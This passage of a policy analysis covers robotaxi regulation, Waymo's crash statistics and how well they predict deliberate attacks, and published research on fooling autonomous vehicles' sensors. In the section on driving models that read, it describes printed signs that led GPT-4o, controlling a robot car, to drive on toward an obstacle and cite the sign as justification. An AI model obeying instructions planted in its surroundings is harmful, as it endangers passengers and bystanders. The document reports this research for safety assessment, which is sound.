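Courts do not excuse a particular wrong because the person who committed it has a good record. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they would apply the same rule to a computer driver.

American vehicle regulation works similarly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pursues recalls over specific defects and has not historically judged a vehicle by whether it reduces harm overall. For example, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in 2022 because their software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Under this approach, regulators would ask whether a car's weakness to cones is an unreasonable risk, no matter how many pedestrians the car avoids hitting.

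According to Koopman and Widen, whether a risk is unreasonable under American law depends on several factors: how useful the product is, how many people it exposes, how severe and how likely the harm is, the state of the art, whether a better design exists and whether anyone could feasibly remove the risk. The lack of a fix therefore counts in the manufacturer's favour but doesn't settle the matter. It does little to excuse a car that stays stopped after the person who used cones to stop it has left, because engineers could probably teach it to start moving again.

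Koopman's own position is stricter. He lists eight constraints, one of which rules out any unresolved defect of the kind that would lead to a recall. He considers a design that breaks even one constraint unacceptable, however well it does on the others, though he insists that perfection is not the goal. His position on the Denver case therefore depends on whether being trapped by cones is a recall-type defect. If it is, he would have to withhold the cars until Waymo fixed it.

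NHTSA has moved closer to that view on a related problem. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers that cars which repeatedly block emergency vehicles show a "functional insufficiency", and he refused to call this a rare edge case, according to CoMotion's *The Trump administration’s warning to AV companies*. Morrison was not writing about attacks, but somebody who boxes in a robotaxi outside a fire station causes the same blockage.

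If a car would cut deaths by 80% but is kept off the road because it fails one constraint, people die whom it would have saved. Koopman accepts this, and would begin with cars that may save somewhat fewer lives but meet every constraint. He relies largely on a prediction that the public will reject cars whose victims form an obvious pattern, but the objection to moving risk onto other people would hold even if the public accepted these cars.

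Requiring a safety case to name interference and argue for accepting the remaining risk is much less demanding than imposing Koopman's eight constraints. A manufacturer can meet this requirement without solving interference. It delays deployment for as long as it takes to write an honest argument and fix whatever the argument shows is easy to fix.

### "Prove it before you deploy it"

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had long promoted robotaxis when he wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, in mid-July 2026. "Prove it before you deploy it," he wrote (Alvarez, 2026, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*). In the next sentence, he asked operators to show through tests and exercises that they are ready for major events, which is a narrower demand than solving every known failure first.

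Two incidents prompted the letter: dozens of Waymos stalled in the crowds at the Fourth of July fireworks, and a power cut in December 2025 left traffic signals dark. Both were problems of congestion and infrastructure, not deliberate interference. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* lists four demands. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) adds a fifth, for a working override, which followed reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had failed on 4 July.

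| Lurie's demand | Problem behind it | Use against deliberate interference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep disabled cars from blocking traffic lanes | Stalled cars trapped shuttle buses | Some, if staff can move a car while someone is still obstructing it |
| Change routes and service during emergencies | Cars got stuck in gridlock and at dark signals | Keeps other cars away, once the operator knows of the attack |
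| Share live operating data with the city | City agencies wanted to see what the fleet was doing | Could help police to find an attacked car |
| Show by testing that cars can handle large events | Crowds of more than 100,000 | Only if the tests include people who try to stop the cars |
| A working manual override | Reported failures on 4 July | Lets a firefighter move a trapped car, but gives attackers a control to abuse |

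As the press reported them, all five demands concern congestion and emergencies, not deliberate interference. They would help against interference only where an attack leaves the car in the same state as a traffic jam does. The override can help in an attack, but it can also be a target. Bloomfield's group had this kind of trade-off in mind when it warned that extra protective systems can give attackers more to aim at.

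In the same week, San Francisco resident Sherman Watson described being attacked in a Waymo in May, according to SFist. He sat in the front passenger seat of the immobilised car for about ten minutes while two vandals smashed the windscreen, and he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. Even perfect preparation for the fireworks might not have enabled the operator to help him.

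Lurie did not ask for a ban, and he has little authority over the cars, which the state regulates. He later backed a federal bill that would make companies communicate better with emergency services, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, was blunter. "I just don't think this is ready right now," he said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He described lines of robotaxis in which the first car gets confused and the rest turn into "paperweights" behind it.

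Cycling and walking groups have argued for the longest delays to service. Streetsblog SF's *Bike Coalition Pushes Back Against Robot Car Testing in San Francisco* (2018) reports that after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition asked California to issue no permits until federal investigators had finished their work. The investigators published their findings in November 2019, so the halt would have lasted about twenty months.

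In 2025 the coalition and three other groups opposed a narrower step, Lurie's decision to let Waymo onto Market Street. In a statement published in Streetsblog SF's *Advocates Denounce Mayor Lurie's Decision to Allow Waymo on Market Street* (2025), they credited five years without private cars with making the street far safer and its buses and trams faster. The groups were worried about crashes and traffic, but their reasoning also applies to attacks, since a car that cannot get out of the way after a power cut probably can't when somebody has boxed it in either.

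Narrowing the service works best when the time and place of the trouble are known in advance. For example, an operator can keep its cars away from the waterfront on the night of the fireworks. But an attacker chooses the time and place, and can follow the cars to whichever streets remain open. Narrowing will therefore do little to reduce the number of attacks, but it can limit the harm they cause. A car that stops on a quiet 25 mph street is less likely to get someone killed than one that stops on a motorway or at a hospital entrance.

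Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from big events could work in the short term but not permanently, because janitors still have to get home at night and emergency room technicians still have to reach the hospital. That argument is strong in a city where people rely on robotaxis, but weaker where they can still call a human driver, as they can in San Francisco today. Smith also called the July stoppages a red flag and warned that next time people could be trapped.

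### The industry's objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, wrote to NHTSA in February 2026 about the UN rules, then still in draft. The draft would have manufacturers address "reasonably foreseeable" situations in their safety cases, but it didn't define how to measure foreseeability or how many situations are enough. The Alliance objected that without a benchmark, the obligation never ends and manufacturers face "an infinite test space".

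The Alliance supports safety cases in principle, along with an unreasonable-risk threshold, and it backed adoption of the UN rules. It asked for practical guidance on when a manufacturer has covered enough.

Deliberate interference is the hardest case for the draft's wording, because people keep finding new ways to interfere. If engineers design a car to deal with cones, somebody will try a shopping trolley, a row of rental scooters or a cardboard wall, so no test programme can cover every method in advance.

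The objection only partly succeeds against conditional deployment. A safety case can group attacks by their result instead of listing every object that could stop a car. "The car cannot move and has a passenger inside" is then one hazard, whether the cause is a cone or a trolley, and the manufacturer can test how the car and its remote staff respond. California law already sets a time limit for one such response, giving companies 30 seconds to connect emergency responders with a remote assistant who can affect the car's movement. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objects that the state's rules rely on companies to certify in their permit applications that they meet this limit, and do not require regular data on whether they do.

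Manufacturers also cannot claim that the common attacks are unforeseeable. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) gives "unwanted public interaction" as an example of why a driverless car might stop in a traffic lane. Wagner and Carlan ask for enough evidence at launch to expect a low risk, followed by monitoring. They reject the idea that a safety case must prove everything at launch, but they warn against setting low standards at the start on the promise that later updates will fix the problems.

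The objection is much stronger on how small the remaining risk has to be. Koopman would give everyone with a stake a say in the thresholds, but sets no limit on how many constraints they can add. Koopman and Widen accept that some requirements may not exist yet, because courts have yet to decide the cases that will create them. A manufacturer could therefore in good faith do everything they ask and still not know whether it had finished, so somebody with authority has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough.

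The Alliance's alternative doesn't draw that line either. The Alliance rejects the UN draft's comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" because nobody can yet measure that standard. In the meantime, it recommends relying on the absence of unreasonable risk, which has no numerical threshold.

Another of the Alliance's complaints may matter more in practice. Safety cases and incident reports create a written record that the other side in an American lawsuit can demand to see. The Alliance worries about this mainly in combination with absolute rules, such as the draft's requirement that the car's driving must not cause collisions. But a company that writes "a stranger with two cones can trap our passenger, and we accept this risk" has also given that passenger's lawyer evidence against it. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave interference out of the safety case. To prevent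 that, supporters of conditional deployment would need a regulator that treats omitting the risk as worse than admitting it.

The objection succeeds almost completely against a demand to withhold service until the cars can handle attacks in general. The next attack may be a new one, so nobody could show that the condition had been met, and the cars would stay off the road indefinitely. The objection has much less force against demands that name a particular failure. The Bicycle Coalition's halt would have ended with one investigation. Lurie's exercises could specify the size of the crowd, the number of stalled cars and the time allowed to clear them. A regulator could withhold service until a car boxed in by cones drives off within two minutes of someone removing them, and a manufacturer could show that on a test track in an afternoon.

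## Whether miles driven can show safety against attackers

Operators cite miles driven as evidence that their cars are safe overall. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had in the same places. How much we can learn about safety against attackers from this record depends on what Waymo counts and whether past miles can predict people's future behavior.

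### How Waymo gets to 82%

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,023. The count includes any crash that injured someone inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. The gap is proportionally wider for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with three for Waymo and 58 for the benchmark.

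Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes motorways, where its own cars have driven too little for a comparison. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because some areas are much more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury crash count because, by a federal estimate, police never hear about roughly a third of these crashes. Without that correction, the gap between the human and Waymo rates would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

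Waymo acknowledges several limits. The human average it uses as a benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody publishes the figures needed for a comparison with taxi drivers. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day. The total also pools many versions of the software, so it doesn't describe any particular car on the road today. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough to draw a firm conclusion about them.

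The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with the same method. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 1.28 crashes per million miles that met this test, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction for injury crashes alone was 81%, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which almost exactly matches Waymo's own figure. IIHS got the mileage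 from Waymo, so the check is not wholly independent, and companies disclose mileage voluntarily (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

The two analyses seem to differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. This is probably partly because California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. Missing human crashes would make the robotaxis look worse by comparison. Waymo (2025) cited the gap in police records when it removed police-reported crashes from its public page.

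*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The second comparison largely rebuts some critics' view, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that Waymo's safety figures mostly show what automatic emergency braking can do.

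Koopman complains, also in Infobae, that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. The 82% figure could still be right, but the complaint matters here because most deliberate interference so far has fallen into those categories.

### Which attacks become crashes

Waymo's analysis never mentions vandalism, obstruction or assaults on passengers. But Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, so its totals may still include incidents of this kind that meet the federal definition of a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It also counts a driverless car as involved if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision.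 Waymo's comparison is narrower. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and those in which the Waymo was properly parked, and its 82% figure covers only crashes that injured somebody. These rules would apply to likely incidents roughly as follows.

| Incident | Reportable as a crash? | Part of the 82%? |
|---|---|---|
| Cones trap a car and nobody touches it | No | No |
| A trapped car delays an ambulance | No | No |
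| A driver cuts in and brakes on purpose, the Waymo hits the car and someone is hurt | Yes | Yes |
| Another car hits a Waymo that cones have stopped, and someone is hurt | Yes | Yes |
| A driver nudges a Waymo on purpose and does $500 of damage | No, since June 2025 | No |
| A vandal smashes the windscreen but the passenger is unhurt | Arguable | No |
| A stranger punches the passenger through an open window | Probably not | Probably not |

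In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed its rules so that companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits theirs, nobody is hurt and the damage is $1,000 or less. A nudge that does $500 of damage therefore drops out of the data. Waymo stopped comparing its crashes of all severities combined with human ones because, according to its release notes, no human benchmark has such a lopsided threshold. NHTSA can still investigate incidents that are not crashes, but the public lost the part of the data where low-level harassment was most likely to appear.

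People can disagree about whether an attack did any damage. Stumpf reports that the Denver district attorney's office doubted that the eggs amounted to a crime "because there was no damage". Waymo says it had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. The eggs would not affect the 82% in either case, because they injured nobody. Waymo's figures also stop at June, three months before the company opened in Denver.

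Some interference does get into crash data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove with trained operators on board. It records one simulated collision in which the Waymo ran into a vehicle that had cut in front of it and immediately braked, which the company's researchers called "consistent with antagonistic motive". Aggressive drivers do this to human drivers too, so the benchmark also includes it. Crash data miss the obstruction that works only on robotaxis. IIHS's study has the same gap because, as ConsumerAffairs explains, its researchers removed reports in which no collision had happened, a sensible filter for a study of crashes.

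Crash rates also omit some benefits of robotaxis. A robotaxi has no driver for a passenger to rob, and no driver who could assault a passenger.

### What a clean record proves

Even a count that found no harmful attacks would raise the question of how much a clean record proves. That argument goes back to *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers. Kalra co-wrote RAND's deployment model a year later.

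If each mile independently carries a probability p of a harmful event, the chance of driving N miles without one is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. The usual 95% standard rules out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.05 gives pN = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/N. By the same rule, the 400 clean runs in the cone test could not rule out failure rates up to about 3 in 400.

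American drivers killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, the year that Kalra and Paddock used. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) takes that figure as its starting point. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to drive that far. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo, so they cover 275 million miles in about sixteen months.

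The number of miles needed grows quickly once deaths occur. If a fleet's true death rate is about 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing this would take roughly 5 billion miles, over which about 43 people would die. At Waymo's present pace, driving that far would take 24 years.

The rule also works when events have occurred, but the numerator is larger, rising from 3 to about 7.8 after three events. Waymo's three serious crashes are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 0.029 per million miles, which is still about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Waymo's miles are strong evidence about the kinds of serious crashes its cars have faced throughout those miles.

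### When someone copies an attack

The arithmetic depends on next year's miles being like last year's. They never quite are, because operators add motorways or snowy cities, or change the software. Engineers can often allow for such changes by working out how much more dangerous the new roads are for human drivers, or by waiting until the cars have driven enough miles on them. Attacks, unlike snow, can become more common because somebody has posted a video of one.

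The numbers in this example are invented, except for the weekly mileage. Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles without a harmful attack. The upper bound on the attack rate is then 3 in 270 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year, so a safety engineer might tell the regulator to expect no more than about two harmful attacks next year. Then somebody publishes a working attack method. Fifty people each try it 20 times, and it succeeds one time in ten, which makes 100 successful attacks.

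That makes 1,000 attempts and 100 harmful attacks in a year, or about 48 harmful attacks per 100 million miles, more than forty times the bound. The engineer's arithmetic was correct, and bad luck doesn't explain the gap. The 5% chance of error covers a fleet whose true rate was high all along but whose record was clean by chance. Here the true rate was low, then rose because people learned how to attack the vehicles.

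A rate per mile is also a poor measure of such attacks. If the fleet had driven twice as far, the rate would have halved to 24 per 100 million miles, but the same 100 attacks would have succeeded.

In a small real-world case, one person in Denver egged Waymo cars about thirty times over roughly three months. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles nationwide in that period, so he alone caused about 60 incidents per 100 million miles across the entire fleet. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents would not count against the hypothetical bound, but no analysis of the miles driven up to June could have predicted them.

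Insurers can price car theft without knowing who will steal a car next year, because many thieves act more or less independently and use methods that are already common. Harassment of robotaxis may settle into a similar pattern, which a manufacturer could then forecast from experience. Such a forecast would still be wrong in a year when a new method spreads.

Statisticians can handle a rate that drifts, for example by giving old miles less weight than new ones. If the engineer counts only the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between March and June, the bound rises to 6 per 100 million, which is still eight times too low for the copied attack. To get a bound high enough to cover that attack, the engineer would have to count only the last eleven days of driving, and a bound that high would hardly reassure a regulator.

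Insurers use credibility weighting, which blends a company's own claims with those of a wider group and relies more on the company's record as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this to driverless cars that move into new conditions, with Waymo's mileage as the test case. The wider group's claims help when the cars move to a new city, where others have already driven, but they help much less with a new attack because nobody has a record of it.

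Mileage data are better for detecting a change than for predicting one. The old bound allowed two harmful attacks a year. If there were a hundred a year, or about two a week, an operator who counted them would know within a month that the old rate no longer held. Outsiders would find out later, because Waymo publishes its figures quarterly, and its June data were in the news in late September. IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion, Infobae reports. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, and Teoh and colleagues consider their method of coding each account by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

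*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. A wave of attacks might show up as an unusual rise in one type's share. But the types describe how vehicles collided, not why, and the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's method assumes no knowledge of a fleet before its first mile. Bayesian statistics instead starts from a prior, which sets out how probable each possible rate was before the test, and revises it with the evidence. Engineers can rarely defend a complete prior, but conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies to cars, doesn't require one. In its simple form, engineers state only their confidence, θ, that the rate is no higher than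 some very low target ε. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the car among those that fit this statement.

Say the engineers want to rule out any rate above p. If the fleet has had no failures, the least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above p. After N clean miles, the odds that the rate is acceptable are then:

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)N)

Suppose simulation and track tests have made the engineers 90% confident, or given them odds of 9 to 1, that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. By the formula, they would need about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. The 2019 paper gives the same figure. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence.

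| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 75% | 171 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

This is a sensible method for ordinary driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents it as a way to shorten road testing to a feasible length when confidence is already fairly high. It does not make testing feasible for a fleet that does kill people. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeats the calculation with 43 deaths and finds that the miles needed are prohibitive under every method it compares, including this one.

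A clean mile is evidence that a car is safe because a dangerous car would have been more likely to fail during it. But someone who has worked out how to stop the whole fleet might wait until New Year's Eve to do it. The miles before then would be clean whether or not this attacker exists, so they are no evidence either way. The exponent in e^((p − ε)N) becomes 0, and the factor becomes 1. If engineers were 90% confident before 69 million clean miles that no such attacker existed, they are still 90% confident afterwards.

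The starting confidence is also much harder to justify. Engineers can test brakes, but they can't test how many people will watch a video of an attack with a traffic cone and copy it. The method also assumes that the rate is unknown but fixed, whereas a published attack changes it. Assuming the worst that attackers might do doesn't solve this problem, because the worst is an attack on every car, and no number of past miles can rule that out.

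### Counting attempts instead of miles

A manufacturer can measure how often an attempted attack works, even though it can't control how many people will try one. The rule of 3/N applies to attempts as well as miles. If testers try the copied method 300 times on a track and it never succeeds, its success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In the invented example, cutting the method's success rate from one in ten to one in a hundred would reduce the number of harmful attacks from 100 to 10. Security standards take a related approach, rating an attack by how feasible it is instead of how often it has happened.

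Testers' attempts, however, are not a fair sample of attackers' attempts. Suppose the method works only when the cones stand in one of a hundred possible positions. Testers who choose positions at random will measure a success rate of about 1%. But if fifty people have all watched a video of the position that works, nearly all of their 1,000 attempts will succeed and cause harm.

The 300 runs are therefore good evidence only if the testers were looking for the position that defeats the car and changed their approach whenever an attempt failed, as an attacker would. A software update may make a previously harmless position dangerous, so they would have to search again after each update. An assessor needs to know who chose the positions and how hard they searched, as well as how many runs the car passed.

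## How well sensor deception works on real vehicles

For about a decade, researchers have measured how often sensor deception succeeds, and some of their success rates are close to 100%. Most of those rates show how often a program mislabelled an image or missed an object, rather than how often a car ran a stop sign or hit something, and the two kinds of rate can differ greatly.

### Stickers, projectors and lasers

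The best-known experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018), used black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make software mistake it for a different sign chosen in advance. The software made that mistake in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. It was a classifier, a program that receives a picture of a sign and names its type, and it was not connected to a car's brakes.

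A driving system also needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection to an early version of the sticker work. Researchers later made signs that fool detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to its software.

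In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected images of people and road signs, and two driver-assistance products, Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X and the Mobileye 630 warning device, treated them as real. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian even though its forward radar gets no echo from a projection.

Researchers took longer to test attacks on lidar outside the laboratory. A lidar detects objects from the reflections of its own laser pulses, so a stronger laser can add false reflections or drown out the real ones. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented in 2025) lists the earlier physical tests, which began in 2015 at a range of one metre. Before that paper, the longest range was 15 metres, the fastest target moved at 5 km/h, and nobody had attacked a vehicle while driving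 software was controlling it.

### From a misread frame to a missed stop

In a 2024 paper, *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues complained that researchers rarely know how their attacks affect the safety of the whole car. In the usual design, a tracker links the detector's sightings of an object from frame to frame before the car plans its path, so the car doesn't lose track of the object when the camera briefly misses it.

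Hiding a real object from a car that retains detections across frames is much harder than making it detect something that isn't there. Suppose a detector misses an altered stop sign in 70% of frames, and the car captures 20 frames on its approach. If the frames were independent and one detection were enough to make the car stop, the attack would succeed on about one approach in 1,250. Under the same assumptions, a fake stop sign that the detector accepts in only 5% of frames would stop the car on 64% of approaches. Real frames are not independent, and real trackers usually require more than one detection, but the imbalance remains.

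In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the first kind of attack on a simulated car. They printed stop signs from published attacks, filmed them along a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the detection rates into a simulator that included a tracker, a planner and brakes. On average the attacks succeeded against the detectors about 45% of the time, and the best did so 71% of the time. The car never ran a stop sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

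The altered signs fooled the detector at distances that didn't affect braking. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found one of the altered signs in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake. The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and tracker, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. A tracker therefore protects well against attackers who ignore it, but much less against those who plan for it.

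Much of the same team, at the University of California, Irvine, then tested production cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025, they borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, to conceal which four they used. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car at 5 mph from about 50 metres away towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs that carried reproductions of three published attacks.

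Researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, the attack succeeded all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Three failures in three runs rule out only success rates above about 63%, so the test cannot show that any one combination is harmless. But the attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs, which shows that they rarely transfer to cars they weren't designed for. The low speed probably helped the cars too, since a slow approach gives the camera more frames in which to detect the sign.

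The team also found a likely reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to keep it from recognising the sign at every moment when it otherwise could. When the researchers allowed for this memory, the calculated success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

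These tests covered driver assistance, with a human driver still responsible for stopping, and the researchers judged each run by whether the car displayed the sign. Some attacks on driver assistance do succeed against the whole car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites one in which patches on the road surface made a car using automated lane centring leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. The paper concludes that researchers should test attacks on real hardware that acts on what it perceives.

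### Hiding a pedestrian from a lidar

The laser experiments by Sato and colleagues come closest to real road conditions. On a closed test road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. A roadside device aimed a laser at the lidar from up to 110 metres away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

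Their figures also include how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack, which matters for interpreting the success rates. The table shows how often it missed the pedestrian with each of two lidars, with the attacks at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
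| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Livox lidar, the attack clearly hid the pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away. Braking from 60 km/h alone takes all 20 metres, and half a second of reaction time adds another eight. The Hesai lidar checks whether a returning pulse is its own, so the team needed a more elaborate attack. That attack worked beyond 40 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% success rate there shows no effect.

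A person was driving in all these runs, so they show what the lidar and detector missed, not what a driverless car would have done. To test that, the team used a small research vehicle controlled by Autoware, a popular open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV when there was no attack, but drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h under attack. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when the team created a false wall. It stopped and stayed there while the attack lasted.

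Sato and colleagues think a crash at speed is very likely feasible. Their evidence supports most of the steps, since the aiming worked at 60 km/h and the driving software did hit the pedestrian obstacle when it could not detect it. But their vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether cameras and radar would have detected the pedestrian.

Attackers can deceive a lidar with ordinary mirrors as well as lasers. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to make objects appear or disappear, which disrupted Autoware and led to dangerous driving, though the driving was simulated. Attackers can also target the way a car works out its position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack meant to push a robot out of its lane by corrupting the scans it matches to find its position. The researchers assumed that the robot used no other sensor for this, whereas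 self-driving cars typically combine several. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues extended the attack to busy urban scenes, where earlier versions often failed, and developed a defence against it.

### Driving models that read

Some newer systems replace the chain of separate programs with one model that turns camera images directly into a path. Some of these models also understand language, so the words on a sign can influence how the vehicle drives. The older evidence about trackers and planners may not apply to these systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on how sensor errors spread through a vehicle's software, but left these designs out.

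Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed instructions on a small robot car that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide what to do. A second robot blocked the car's way, so the correct decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed about 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the other robot and 93% with a sign at the side. One of GPT-4o's answers mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go on. Another model, InternVL, was wrong 17% of the time without a sign, 54% with a sign on the other robot and 42% with a sign at the side.

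On road images, the signs made GPT-4o give the wrong instruction in 82% of scenes that the researchers had not used to design them, compared with 2% without a sign. This is a large effect, and producing it takes only a printed sheet. But the researchers used two off-the-shelf, general-purpose models that nobody had trained to ignore strangers' instructions, and their vehicle had no separate program that would refuse to drive into an obstacle.

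Sensor deception can endanger a passenger without causing a crash. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a vehicle drives in front of a camera-based car and uses a rear-mounted screen to draw the car off its route, while the car keeps obeying traffic rules. In simulation, the attack brought the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small model car. A robotaxi operator could detect this attack by checking the car's route record against the passenger's requested destination, but no one was monitoring the simulated cars in this way.

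*Off the Rails* (2026) shows that an attack's success rate can be misleading for such models. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions achieved a "100% success rate" against all four models tested, but the collision rate of the two worst affected rose only from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch of random texture also scored 100% against one model without changing its collision rate. Over a larger set of recordings, the patch attack led to collisions in 13.6% of cases. Altering the camera's pixels directly, which someone in the street can't do, raised that to 38.4%.

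*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. Random misspellings and scrambled words in the text command made the simulated car deviate substantially in up to 72% of cases, and collisions increased. This is limited evidence about sensor deception, because the researchers changed the text command and not the camera images. An attacker would need a way to alter that text, for example through a faulty voice interface.

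### Tests on robotaxis

Very few published experiments have tested the robotaxis that now carry the public. Researchers can rent a Camry, but a robotaxi is much harder to get onto a private track. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues warned companies that make highly automated cars with lidar. They acknowledged that Waymo's cars may have their own countermeasures.

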